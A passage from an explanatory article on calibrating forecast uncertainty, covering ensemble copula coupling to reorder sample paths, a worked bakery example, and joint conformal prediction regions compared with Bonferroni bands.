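The advantage shrinks at longer horizons, because a GARCH forecast returns to its long-run average within several steps. At nine to sixteen days, the correction did not help for nitrogen dioxide (9.5 points before and after) and helped only slightly for bikes (8.9 to 8.1). At the 95% level, adaptive conformal inference became competitive for the river at long range. The result needs wider testing, because the method's inventors ran the comparison and used only four daily series. Still, the volatility correction is the best-supported choice here for short-range forecasts whose errors come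 in clusters.

### Correcting whole paths

All these methods change the interval for each step but not the sample paths. Suppose the overconfident bakery model predicts seven independent days. The baker can relabel the daily quantiles until each daily interval covers 80%, but the 80% interval for the week's total, computed from the old paths, still covers only 64%. Drawing new values for each day from the corrected distributions doesn't solve this in general, because correcting each quantity separately loses the dependence between quantities, as *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) explains for weather forecasts.

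Weather forecasters solve this by reordering. The method, called ensemble copula coupling, comes from *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013), and it carries over directly to sample paths:

1. At each step, rank the N original paths from lowest to highest.
2. Take N values from the corrected distribution for that step, at levels 1/(N + 1), 2/(N + 1), …, N/(N + 1). *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression* (2014) uses these levels.
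3. Give the lowest corrected value to the path that ranked lowest, the second lowest to the next path, and so on.

With four paths, two days and a corrected distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the corrected values for each day are 83, 95, 105 and 117:

| Path | Original Monday, Tuesday | Total | Corrected Monday, Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92, 95 | 187 | 83, 95 | 178 |
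| B | 105, 112 | 217 | 105, 117 | 222 |
| C | 98, 90 | 188 | 95, 83 | 178 |
| D | 110, 104 | 214 | 117, 105 | 222 |

Path D still has the busiest Monday and path B the busiest Tuesday, but the totals now range from 178 to 222 instead of 187 to 217. We can compute totals, peaks and threshold events from the corrected paths as before.

Reordering assumes that the original ranks reflect the correct dependence. If a model draws two days independently when their true correlation is 0.8, its 90% interval for the two-day total covers only 78% of outcomes, even if each day's distribution is perfect. A forecaster who suspects that the dependence is wrong can take the ranks from past observations, as the Schaake shuffle does. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) also describes a "dual" version of ensemble copula coupling, which adjusts the original forecasts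 before using their ranks.

If the baker needs only the week's total, recalibrating the total directly is simpler. Each past Sunday then gives one forecast total and one actual total, and relabelling or split conformal prediction works as it does for a single day. This corrects the total's interval for errors in both the daily spreads and the dependence between days, but it doesn't correct forecasts of anything else, such as the busiest day.

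### Joint conformal regions

A conformal band for the whole path can use the earlier method, replacing the largest deviation of each sampled path with the largest scaled error in each past forecast window. With 104 Sundays, the 95th smallest of these maxima sets the width of a 90% band. If it is 2.6, the band extends 2.6 model standard deviations to each side at every step. The guarantee requires the windows to be exchangeable, but the steps inside a window can depend on each other in any way.

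The Bonferroni correction needs far more past windows than the method based on the maximum, which works with nine. For a week of daily forecasts, each interval must hold with a probability of 98.6%, which requires at least 69 windows. A forecast of 24 hourly steps requires 239.

A band also includes combinations to which the model assigns very low probability, such as a Monday value at the top and a Tuesday value at the bottom when the two usually move together. *SPACE* (2026) replaces the band with an ellipsoid whose shape comes from the forecaster's sample paths and whose size comes from past outcomes. For two normally distributed steps with a correlation of 0.8, a 90% ellipse has 56% of the area of the Bonferroni rectangle. The ellipse is harder to use on a chart, however, because it extends 2.15 standard deviations from the centre at each step, compared with 1.96 for the rectangle.

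Joint coverage, like one-step coverage, can be right on average but wrong under particular conditions. In one simulation in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026), Bonferroni rectangles with a 90% target contained 92% of the paths overall, but only 68% in one part of the data and 96% in another. The paper's method, which gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one, kept coverage close to 90% in each part at horizons of 3 and 10 steps, and its prediction regions were typically smaller. When few past cases are similar, a single extreme error can make the prediction region very large.
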